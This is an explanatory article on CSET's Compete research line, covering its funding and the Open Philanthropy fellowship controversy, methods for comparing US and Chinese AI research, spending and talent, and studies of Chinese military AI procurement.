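# CSET's Compete research line on American and Chinese AI competitiveness

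## What is CSET's Compete research line?

Compete is a research line at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington. Its researchers study how technological innovation affects American national power. Most of their work on artificial intelligence (AI) compares the United States with China: how much research each country produces, where the money and trained people go, what the Chinese military buys, and to what extent China can make its own chips. They write for American policymakers, and much of their advice is about which technology China should be able to buy.

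### CSET and its funders

Georgetown launched CSET in January 2019. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had previously run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. Dewey Murdick, until then CSET's head of data science, took over in 2021. Helen Toner, another member of the founding team, became interim executive director in September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). By August 2026 she was executive director, according to CSET's *Helen Toner* page.

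The founders wanted policy advice that rested on data, and they hired data scientists and Chinese-language specialists alongside former officials. CSET now holds nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis. It publishes some of this material as free online tools through the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), including a map of the world's research literature and a guide to the chip supply chain. Its staff have also translated more than 190 Chinese documents on AI into English, according to CSET's *Must Read Research*. The translations address a gap that Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) pointed out in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*: Chinese experts closely followed American work on AI and translated it, while few American experts did the same for Chinese work.

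Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provided most of the money for this work. Its page for the launch grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, lists a first award of $55 million over five years and another $8 million in January 2021. In August 2021 Open Philanthropy added $38.92 million over three years. The three grants total about $102 million, consistent with the more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025 that CSET announced in 2021. Other foundations gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant page of March 2022 lists $3 million for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, and the foundation gave $275,000 in general support in October 2024.

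Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for the launch grant are a little surprising, given what Compete went on to study. It wrote that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can contribute to an arms race. It hoped that better-informed officials would take those dangers seriously. It also had doubts: advice on AI might be premature, attention from a security think tank might bring on regulation too early, and the case for the grant depended heavily on Matheny. Still, Open Philanthropy renewed its support in the year Murdick replaced him.

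In October 2023, Politico's reporting on Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington set off a public controversy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, recounted Politico's report that the organisation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Congress was considering regulating. They also feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind technology firms immediately. The AI researcher Deborah Raji objected to the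 licensing of AI developers, which she believed Open Philanthropy was promoting. She argued that only some companies could cope with licensing and that it would entrench them.

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that the foundation was separate from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that runs the fellowship. His reply appears in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, an article in The New American, a partisan magazine hostile to the network. He said Horizon had started the programme as a consultant to Open Philanthropy until it could set up its own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing them. Lazzaro noted that the arrangement was also lawful, because a 1970 statute lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people on loan to the government. But Levine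 answered the concern about control better than the one about money, since Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

The dispute extends to CSET because the same foundation was its main funder and had once employed Toner. Murdick had given CSET's position in its 2021 statement, two years before the article, saying that experts shaped the research agenda and that the funding model freed researchers from short-term project deliverables. That is a fair point about individual reports, since general support isn't tied to a particular conclusion. It is less reassuring about the choice of subjects, because a think tank that depends on one donor has reason to choose subjects that interest that donor. The complaint about long-term risks doesn't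 fit Compete well, as its staff mostly write about trade, investment and purchasing. The Washington Examiner came closer to Compete's subject when it observed that national security hawks and effective altruists both tend to favour restrictions on chip sales to China. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and critics link Open Philanthropy to it.

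CSET's donors have since changed. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not list Open Philanthropy among that year's donors. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and Craig Falls, an individual donor, each gave at least $1 million. Nvidia, whose chips are central to the export debate, gave between $1,000 and $14,999. That sum is tiny, but it gives anyone who worries about CSET's funders a reason to consider the chip industry too.

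### What Compete covers

The topics on CSET's *Compete* page include research and development policy, science and technology strategy, and research security, which means protecting research from theft or unwanted transfer. They also include investments and incentives that strengthen innovation, export controls and sanctions, trade rules, and antitrust policy.

Compete's remit is wide enough to overlap with CSET's other research lines. CSET has listed *China's Embodied AI*, a December 2025 report on Chinese robots and drones as a route to human-level AI, under both Compete and Peer Watch, the line that documents how countries such as China acquire and develop technology, according to CSET's *Peer Watch* page. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of military tenders, appears under Compete, but two of its three authors, Emelia Probasco and Sam Bresnick, are listed as staff on CSET's *Applications*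 page, which covers the line on how the United States and its allies can use AI. A press item about Chinese lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns onto a wafer with light, appears on both the Compete page and CSET's *Supply Chains* page. The Workforce line studies the supply of AI workers in the United States and China, which any account of competitiveness has to include.

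It is unclear whether CSET has a Compete team. Its 2025 annual report describes the work of seven teams: Applications, Biotech, CyberAI, Data, Governance, Peer Watch and Workforce. Neither Compete nor Supply Chains has an entry. According to the report, the Data team updated the chip supply-chain tool, the Governance team presented it to policy experts, and the Applications team did the research on Chinese military contracts. The Compete page lists only two people, Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise. Most likely, Compete is now a subject heading on CSET's website under which staff from several teams publish. CSET has not announced such a change, so this is an inference from how it presents its work.

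CSET continues to study American and Chinese AI competitiveness. Toner's letter in the annual report lists analysis of the two countries' technology ecosystems among the priorities for the coming year, and in September 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Dohmen published a report under Compete on tracking exported AI chips. But CSET's findings on competitiveness are spread across several research labels, so readers need to look beyond Compete to find them.

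### Chips, controls and funds

Much of that work assumes some knowledge of how chips are made and sold. An AI chip is a processor specialised for training AI models (fitting them to data) or for inference (running them afterwards). The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units. Chipmaking equipment, or semiconductor manufacturing equipment, is the machinery that makes, tests and packages chips. Imbrie and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that almost all the equipment makers were American, Dutch or Japanese, and that companies headquartered in Taiwan, the United States and South Korea fabricated nearly all high-end AI chips.

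This concentration gives governments leverage through export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. The US Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, including the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, to which exports need a licence. When the United States sanctioned the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in October 2018, the company lost access to vital equipment and had to stop almost all production.

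Chinese guidance funds combine state and private money to invest in industries the government has chosen. Officials use them to steer capital into AI and chips while leaving some decisions to investors. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces, and military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military development.

### The 2020 framework

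Imbrie, Kania and Laskai made an early attempt to put all of this into one comparison. Their policy brief covers who leads in AI and how anyone would know. They use "comparative advantage" in the title to mean relative strengths that matter strategically, rather than in the strict sense from trade theory, which concerns what a country gives up to produce one good instead of another. They sorted these strengths into ten factors in three groups: the core elements of AI, the enablers that help a country develop it, and the broader drivers of national competitiveness in science and technology. The table below gives their verdicts as of January 2020.

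| Group | Factor | United States in 2020 | China in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core elements | Chips and hardware | Major strength in the near term | Behind, but a long-term challenger |
| Core elements | Data | No general advantage | No general advantage |
| Core elements | Research and algorithms | Shrinking lead in citations; no durable advantage likely | Rising fast; no durable advantage likely |
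| Enablers | Workforce | Strong, above all in top researchers | Smaller, but growing quickly |
| Enablers | Research funding | Slow to raise AI funding | Catching up overall; weak in basic research |
| Enablers | Commercial investment | Larger, more dynamic venture capital | Start-ups raise comparable or larger sums |
| Drivers | Economy and innovation | Key source of the lead; needs sustained investment | Overcoming old weaknesses |
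| Drivers | Education | Strong tradition; weak schools | Uneven, with universities rising in the rankings |
| Drivers | Skilled immigration | Critical advantage, now at risk | Ageing; may struggle to attract immigrants |
| Drivers | Research collaboration | Better placed when it works with allies | Becoming more central |

Overall, the United States had the advantage in the foundations of the field (hardware, talent and basic research) and China in commercial applications. Imbrie and colleagues thought the American strengths would be hard to buy or copy quickly because they had taken decades to build. They were less sure about China. State money might work despite waste, or it might distort the market, and the high valuations of Chinese AI start-ups could be a bubble.

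The United States had a clear lead in chips, but its control over the most advanced ones was weakening. American companies held nearly half of a $469 billion world market in 2018, but many of them only designed chips and left production to factories elsewhere, above all those of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. China planned to spend a reported $100 billion or more over ten years to close the gap. Its own AI chips had so far succeeded mainly at inference, while training still depended on Nvidia. CSET's researchers thought this dependence gave Washington leverage, but warned against overusing it.

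Imbrie and colleagues argued that data helps with particular tasks, so countries' data advantages can be compared only by sector or application. They rejected the popular argument that China would win an AI contest fought with data because it had more than 800 million mobile internet users. Chinese companies had unusually detailed records of domestic shoppers, while the big American companies had users in many more countries. The American military also had sensors around the world, though much of what it collected sat in separate systems in unusable form. Researchers published their methods and shared their software so freely that neither country could expect to keep an advantage in algorithms for long.

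The brief therefore does not name a winner, saying there is "no one formula" for deciding who leads. It gives two reasons. Each country was ahead on different things, and AI advances through long refinement by universities, companies and government together, unlike the space race, which had a single finish line. Any ranking would also require deciding how much a lead in chips is worth against, say, a lead in graduates, a problem the brief leaves implicit and offers no weights to solve. Declining to rank the countries is sound, but an official with a limited budget learns where the country is strong or weak, and much less about which weakness to fix first.

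Single factors were also hard to measure. The size of the American lead in talent, for example, depends on who counts as talent. The brief relies on a Tsinghua University study that counted 28,536 AI specialists in the United States in 2017 and 18,232 in China. For "top" talent, judged by how often others cite a researcher's papers, the same study counted 5,518 in the United States and 977 in China, a more than fivefold gap. A company's nationality can also be unclear. The brief credits American-owned companies with most recent algorithms and gives DeepMind as its example, a laboratory owned by Google but working mainly in London.

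The investment figures are the least reliable. Chinese AI start-ups reportedly raised $7.3 billion in 2017, and the brief reports that total AI financing in China "more than doubled" the next year, to $55.8 billion. The second figure is more than seven times the first, so the two must measure different things, and neither can safely be compared with the $9.3 billion in venture capital that American AI start-ups raised in 2018.

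## How does CSET compare American and Chinese AI research, funding and talent?

The 2020 framework's investment totals clashed because they measured different things. CSET's own studies try to count the same thing in both countries, whether research papers, public spending, private investment or graduates. The answers still depend heavily on what counts as AI. The clearest example is a CSET study of Chinese state spending. Two months later, another institute recounted part of that spending and got much lower results.

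### Finding the AI papers

Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), in *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, based their definition of AI research on the subject labels scientists choose for their own papers. Researchers usually find AI papers by searching for keywords, but the field's vocabulary changes quickly, and a list of terms that works for 2019 misses much of the work from 2010. People who post papers on arXiv, a public repository for preprints, choose labels for them, and editors review the labels. The CSET team counted a paper as AI if it had at least one of six labels: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, language processing, robotics or multiagent systems. About 107,000 of the 1.06 million papers posted from 2010 to 2019 qualified. The team then used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to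 build a classifier that predicts from titles and abstracts which papers have these labels, and ran it on journal and conference papers without them.

They tested the classifier on arXiv papers held back from training. Of the papers it picked out, 83 percent had an AI label, and it found 85 percent of all the papers with that label. CSET's list of 100 search terms was nearly as precise, at 76 percent, but found only 43 percent of the AI papers. The classifier's accuracy outside arXiv is less certain, because papers in medical or engineering journals have no arXiv labels to check it against. CSET has since updated the classifier, and *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes a merged collection of more than 260 million publications on which CSET runs its models.

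Comparisons of American and Chinese AI research depend on how papers are identified and counted. In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) compared the classifier with a keyword search and a hybrid method from the publisher Elsevier. Of the papers that at least one method identified as AI, only 19 percent were identified by all three. Using the classifier, they found that China overtook the United States in the most-cited 1 percent of AI papers in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, which used a different definition and different rules for affiliations and tied papers, had projected that this would happen in 2025. By subject, China passed the United States in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but had not done so in language processing by the last year of data.

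CSET assigns a paper to a country by where its authors work, regardless of where they come from. If a paper has authors in both the United States and China, CSET now gives each country full credit for it, according to ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*. Murdick and colleagues had earlier counted such papers for neither country.

To see what the papers are about, CSET also sorts them into research clusters. It links papers that cite each other and, since December 2025, papers with similar titles and abstracts. An algorithm then finds groups of papers with many links to each other and few to other papers. Because the algorithm is partly random, CSET ran it five times and discarded any link whose two papers were in the same group fewer than three times. It then grouped the papers again, broke up clusters of fewer than 50 papers and moved those papers to the closest remaining cluster. ETO's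 *Documentation* for the dataset warns that some clusters have no single clear topic, since papers can also be linked by a shared language or professional network.

ETO's Map of Science displays the nearly 92,000 clusters as dots, with related ones close together. Its AI filter selects any cluster in which at least 10 percent of recent papers are about AI, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the map. Because this threshold is low, many of the selected clusters are mostly about other subjects.

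### Who leads in research?

CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* covers 2010 to 2019 and measures quality by citations and by acceptance at 13 top AI conferences. In 2010, Chinese researchers produced half as many papers in the most-cited 5 percent as American researchers did, but by 2019 they had reached parity. China's share of papers at the conferences rose from 13 to 31 percent, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 percent.

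This may be partly because Chinese papers drew more of their citations from within China. Only 35 percent of the citations to highly cited Chinese papers came from outside the country, while American papers were cited more internationally. Papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited AI output in 2019. Together, the two countries published about 65 percent of the world's highly cited AI research.

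The two countries' top papers also differed in subject. China's were concentrated in clusters on general computer vision and on uses of AI in surveillance and industry. American ones were concentrated in new deep learning methods, including transformers (the design behind today's chatbots), and in AI ethics and safety. This difference matters more than the similar totals, because transformers became so important to later AI development.

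CSET later redid the comparison in *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output*, using its classifier and a looser cut-off, the most-cited 10 percent of papers, and found that China moved ahead in 2016. CSET has therefore given three dates for when China caught up, 2016, 2018 and 2019, using different cut-offs and methods. It advises against treating any of these results as a score in an "AI race".

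The newest figures cover 2019 to 2024 and come from ETO's Research Almanac, which draws on the same collection of papers. "Top-cited" means the most-cited 10 percent of each year's papers.

| AI papers in English, 2019–2024 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 459,932 | 261,681 |
| Share of world total | 25% | 14% |
| Growth over the period | 119% | 35% |
| Citations per paper | 22.3 | 33.9 |
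| Top-cited papers | 59,577 | 43,026 |
| Share of top-cited papers | 33% | 24% |

China is now well ahead in both total and top-cited papers. The average American paper still gets more citations, and about 16 percent of American papers are top-cited, compared with 13 percent of Chinese papers. Some of the difference in average citations is probably because China's output grew faster, so its papers are newer on average and have had less time to be cited. Nine of the ten organisations with the most papers are Chinese, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Of the ten with the most top-cited papers, six are Chinese and three are American.

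Hung (2025) reached a similar result in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, using OpenAlex, an open database, and dividing the credit for joint papers between countries. China's share of AI papers rose from under 5 percent in 2000 to nearly 36 percent in 2025, and it recently took the lead in high-impact papers too. Hung's figure is higher than the Almanac's partly because it covers a single recent year rather than six years combined. His check isn't fully independent, because CSET's collection also includes OpenAlex, but it shows that China's lead doesn't depend on giving both countries full credit for joint papers.

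If anything, the Almanac understates China's output, because it now covers only papers with an English title or abstract. CSET's earlier collection included a large Chinese-language database, but Chinese policies have since made such data hard to get, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac. Some American work is missing too, Hung argues, because researchers have moved from universities to technology companies, whose work is less likely to appear in his data.

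Paper counts also don't measure how well a country's AI models perform. China leads in papers, but in late 2026 the strongest models are American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American ones.

### How much did the Chinese state spend?

In 2018 a senior US Air Force general said in a speech that China would spend $70 billion on AI by 2020, up from an estimated $12 billion in 2017. The figure became popular in Washington, although MIT Technology Review called its origin "something of a mystery". Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, tried to estimate from Chinese budget documents how much the government spent on AI research and development in 2018.

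China's Ministry of Finance reported $63.3 billion of research and development spending that year across all fields, of which $9.4 billion went to basic research and $53.9 billion to applied research and experimental development. The ministry did not say how much was for AI. For each of the two sums, Acharya and Arnold therefore chose one well-documented programme to represent it, estimated what percentage of the programme's money went to AI, and applied that percentage to the whole sum.

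CSET estimated China's spending on basic AI research from National Natural Science Foundation of China grants. In a keyword search, AI accounted for 3.1 percent of the grant money. The foundation's own figures for its main programme put AI's share at 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included. Assuming a share of 1 to 3 percent, CSET estimated that the foundation spent $90 million to $290 million on AI.

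AI spending on applied research was harder to estimate. The National Key R&D Programs invite proposals for practical projects, and Acharya and Arnold examined 40 funding calls worth $1.97 billion, with 594 sub-projects. Under a strict rule, 22 sub-projects counted as AI because their descriptions mentioned AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks. Under a generous rule that also accepted "smart" systems, autonomy and robotics, 85 counted. The calls gave no budgets for individual sub-projects, so the researchers assumed that those within a programme received equal amounts. AI's share of the money was then 3 percent under the strict rule and 13 percent under the generous one. They lowered the upper figure to 10 percent, partly because many of the extra projects probably spent heavily on hardware. Applying these percentages to the full $53.9 billion gave an estimate of $1.6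 billion to $5.4 billion.

Acharya and Arnold's military estimate is little more than an upper limit. The ministry's total for science and technology included $44.8 billion that it did not explain. They assumed that all of this money was military, that 60 percent of it went to research and development, and that AI's share of that was between 1 and 10 percent, much as in civilian programmes. They thought the first assumption highly unlikely. Together, the assumptions give a maximum of $2.7 billion, which brings the total to about $8.4 billion when added to the civilian maximum of $5.7 billion.

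CSET's researchers had low to moderate confidence in their main conclusion, that China spent a few billion dollars. They had moderate to high confidence that it was not spending tens of billions a year. The second judgment seems right, because a $70 billion AI budget would have exceeded everything the ministry reported for research and development in all fields in 2018. Still, the general's forecast was for total AI spending in a later year, which could include purchases and investments as well as research, so CSET's estimate doesn't directly refute it.

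The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, published the recount in February 2020. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) covers the same two programmes and the "megaprojects", which support a few strategic industries. CSET had left the megaprojects out of its calculation because the public data were so poor. The table gives the institute's comparison for 2018.

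| Civilian channel | AI spending found by the institute | AI spending attributed to CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Science Foundation | $32 million of $3,250 million examined (1.0%) | $18–54 million of $1,663 million (1.1–3.2%) |
| National Key R&D Programs | $24 million of $3,325 million examined (0.7%) | $62–267 million of $2,056 million (3–13%) |
| Megaprojects | $82 million of $131 million examined | $131 million of $131 million |
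| Total | $138 million | $211–452 million |

Most of the gap comes from the Key R&D Programs, where the institute examined far more funding than CSET and still found less AI. Colvin and colleagues attribute this mainly to their definition of AI, which they chose so that their figure would be comparable with the official American one. The US government divides federal computing research into 11 categories and counts a project as AI only if it doesn't belong mainly in another. A project on intelligent robots would normally go under robotics, even if it involved a lot of machine learning. CSET's generous rule counted such projects in full.

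The American budget gives an idea of how much the narrower definition leaves out. For fiscal year 2020, it had $654.4 million in the AI category and another $319.1 million of AI work in the other categories. If Chinese projects followed the same pattern, the institute's $138 million would become about $205 million, just below CSET's lower figure. This illustration suggests that the definition could account for nearly all of the gap at the low end. Much of the rest of the gap, up to $452 million, comes from CSET's generous rule, which is also a decision about what to call AI.

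The two teams disagreed more fundamentally about whether anyone could estimate a national total. Colvin and colleagues thought no one could, because the Natural Science Foundation and the Key R&D Programs made up only about 10 percent of China's $60 billion in non-defence research spending, and the other 90 percent was even less transparent. Both teams had also picked programmes known to fund AI, so the percentages they found might be too high for the rest. CSET's method is very sensitive to such errors because it applies percentages from a sample of about $2 billion to $53.9 billion in spending. The same method would give a civilian total of only about $0.5 billion if it used the institute's percentages instead of CSET's.

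The institute would reject that figure as well, and it called its own $138 million a lower bound. But the exercise shows that "a few billion" depends on a broad definition of AI, while the case against tens of billions holds even under a narrower one. The military part of the estimate deserves even less weight. MIT Technology Review used it to suggest that the United States might be outspending China on military AI, then corrected the article to treat those numbers more cautiously.

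### State funds and American investors

Neither team counted guidance funds as research spending, because these funds mostly invest in companies. Their announced size can be misleading. Colvin and colleagues found that the $15 billion AI fund Tianjin announced did not appear to be an annual sum, central government money or an actual outlay, though some observers had compared it with American federal research spending. Colvin's team estimated that guidance funds invested no more than $6 billion in 2018. Acharya and Arnold thought the funds might be putting a few billion dollars a year, at most, into private AI activity. CSET's full 2021 report on the funds drew entirely on Chinese-language sources. It found the model to be "no silver bullet" but better in many ways than older forms of industrial policy, according to CSET's summary.

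American investors have also funded Chinese AI companies. In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, Weinstein and Luong (2023) studied deals from 2015 to 2021 in Crunchbase, a commercial database. They found 167 American investors in 401 deals, about 17 percent of the investments they identified in Chinese AI companies. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the money Chinese AI companies raised. Americans contributed only part of that $40.2 billion, but the amount is unknown because several investors usually share a deal and rarely disclose what each one paid.

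The same problem affects the Country Activity Tracker, ETO's online dashboard of AI papers, patents and private investment by country. ETO's *Documentation* for the tracker warns that its cross-border figures count the full value of any deal with at least one investor from the country. The tracker also leaves out investment in publicly traded companies, so it is a poor guide to total AI investment in the United States, where Google, Microsoft and other listed companies are among the biggest spenders.

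### Who trains and keeps the researchers?

CSET's main comparison of doctoral output covers science, technology, engineering and mathematics as a whole. In *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues (2021) projected that Chinese universities would produce more than 77,000 doctoral graduates a year in these subjects by 2025, against about 40,000 in the United States. If the American figure excluded international students, China's lead would be more than three to one. The projections are based on enrolment and don't show how many graduates work on AI or how good they are. The three-to-one ratio is a reasonable guide to the American workforce only if most foreign graduates leave.

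Most top Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2019 have stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) revisited a sample of 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. The sample is small, but the result is close to the roughly 90 percent of Chinese doctoral students who have historically stayed in the United States long term. It is strong evidence against fears of a mass return, especially after years of visa restrictions and suspicion of Chinese scientists.

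A headcount gives every departure equal weight, but some of the ten were unusually influential. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models and other open Chinese models.

The follow-up also can't show how many researchers never came to the United States. At NeurIPS, the share of authors who were of Chinese origin rose from 29 percent in 2019 to nearly half in 2022. Over the same period, the share of authors working at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of China's best researchers are choosing to stay in China from the start, although they caution that the data are limited.

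## What do military purchasing records and chip equipment sales show about China?

After its rough 2019 estimate of Chinese military AI spending, CSET turned from budgets to the notices that the PLA and state-owned arms companies publish when they buy equipment. It tracks China's progress in chipmaking using the revenue that chip equipment makers report. Both sources show what China is doing more directly than budgets or policy speeches do, but they leave a lot out.

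### How CSET reads the notices

The PLA makes many of its purchases through public tenders. A unit publishes a request describing what it wants, companies bid, and an award notice later names the winner and often the price. Sometimes the unit picks a supplier without competition. CSET's 2021 and 2025 studies mainly use award notices, while its 2026 study uses requests.

Most Chinese military purchasing notices have nothing to do with AI. For *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) started with 18,354 public contract awards from April to November 2020, for goods ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. They searched the contract names for 14 broad terms, such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "learning", and found 523 contracts. After reading these, they discarded 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as orders for automatic drilling equipment, and kept the other 343.

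The later studies use a language model for part of this work. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected possible AI awards with a long list of Chinese keywords. They then checked each project title against a second keyword list and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini whether the purchase met their definition of AI-related. If the two results differed, a person decided. The definition is broad and includes data collection and any hardware that may use AI, but not medical equipment. Because the two studies define and find AI purchases differently, comparing their totals doesn't show how much such buying grew after 2020.

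Award notices name the winner but not its owner, so the researchers checked suppliers' websites and business registrations to find out when each was founded and whether it belonged to a larger group. In the 2025 study, they credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent company.

### What did the PLA buy in 2020?

The 343 AI contracts made up 1.9 percent of the public awards, but the AI share was 5 percent among awards by the PLA's five service branches. The largest group, 121 contracts, was for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that the PLA wanted AI partly to weaken the American undersea advantage and to jam American sensors and communications.

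Only 15 contracts were for command and control, although Chinese strategists expect AI to transform it. The most important such projects are probably secret, so the low count may reflect secrecy more than priorities. The categories are also rough. When the researchers checked their labels with Elicit, an AI research assistant, its labels matched theirs in 50 percent of cases, and in 62 percent after they had revised some labels.

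The 205 contracts with a listed price were worth $49 million. To estimate annual spending, Fedasiuk and colleagues took China's official defence budget of $209 billion and assumed that 41 percent went to equipment, as it had in 2017. They multiplied the resulting $86 billion by 1.9 percent, AI's share of the number of contracts, to get $1.6 billion. They call this a floor because it leaves out secret projects and much research. But the estimate treats AI's share of contracts as its share of spending. The true figure could be below $1.6 billion if AI contracts are smaller than the average equipment purchase, which seems likely because the budget also pays for ships and aircraft.

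They used the $2.7 billion ceiling from CSET's 2019 study as their upper figure. They judged Chinese spending to be about equal to the American military's, which was $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020. But only the Chinese figure includes autonomous systems. The United States spent another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Including that brings the American total to between $2.5 billion and $4.8 billion, almost all of it above the Chinese range, so the claim of equal spending looks weak.

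The findings on suppliers are stronger. Of the 273 suppliers named in the contracts, 166 were private companies, most of them small and founded since 2010. Only 22 suppliers, or 8 percent, were on the restriction lists of the US Commerce, Treasury or Defense departments. The South China Morning Post mistakenly reported that only 22 were not restricted.

The unlisted suppliers could not freely buy American technology for the PLA. The United States normally refuses licences for security-related goods if it knows that the buyer is the Chinese military, but this is hard to find out. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, for example, mainly distributed American and Japanese measuring instruments and was not on any American list. In August 2020 it won a contract to supply sensor equipment to China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned group that the Pentagon classes as a Chinese military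 company.

In August 2023 CSET compared Chinese and American military purchases from the same months of 2020, using the seven categories from the 2021 study. It found that the two militaries gave comparable attention to a similar set of AI uses. This suggests that they had similar priorities but does not show that they had similar capabilities. The records were also almost three years old by then and predated ChatGPT.

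### Who sells AI to the PLA?

The 2025 study covers 2,857 AI-related awards from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 awards with a listed price totaled $535.5 million, a tiny fraction of the several hundred billion dollars the Chinese military spends each year. McFaul and colleagues compared only May to December of each year because some contracts from early 2023 were missing. Awards in those months rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The paper reports this as a 16 percent increase, but the increase from its own counts is 20 percent.

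CSET identified 1,560 winners of Chinese military contracts and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two. It sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that don't describe themselves as state-owned.

| Supplier type | Suppliers with two or more awards | Value of their awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
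| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned enterprises won far more money. Eleven of the 15 suppliers with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation won 90. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20.

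These newer companies aren't necessarily independent of the state. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, counts as a nontraditional vendor, but its founder had been a deputy director at a state-owned aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in it. The sale still matters because the PLA had historically bought complete weapons systems only from state-owned enterprises. The data are good evidence that the PLA now buys AI from well beyond the old arms groups. As the researchers acknowledge, the data can't show whether military-civil fusion caused the change, since China's private technology sector was growing quickly anyway.

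The evidence on competition is weaker. All three groups won 61 to 63 percent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, which McFaul and colleagues take as a sign that state-owned enterprises face real rivals. But each notice lists at most three bidders, so many losing bids are missing. The public notices also omit most large weapons contracts, where state-owned enterprises are best protected.

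Civilian universities sell to the PLA too. Of the 51 universities with at least two contracts, 14 had a medium or low risk rating in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of Chinese universities' defence ties, and eight were not in it. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. A foreign university that relied on the tracker alone could miss such work.

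### What does the PLA want next?

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied requests rather than awards. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model and read a large subset by hand. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most robots, vehicles and satellites for later reports.

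Many requests were for decision support systems, which combine data from many sources and suggest what a commander should do. The PLA hopes these will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to find submarines from sonar data, track satellites, or recognise people wearing masks. One unit wanted a deepfake system with a library of video, images, audio and text in at least ten languages, and others wanted tools to detect deepfakes.

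Budgets were mostly small and deadlines short, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many prototypes and expects some to fail. The contract sizes in the earlier studies fit this interpretation. The requests were unusually detailed, probably because the PLA wants bids from commercial companies that have not worked with it before. The PLA also sought advanced chips designed in the United States, and this finding soon became part of the debate over export controls.

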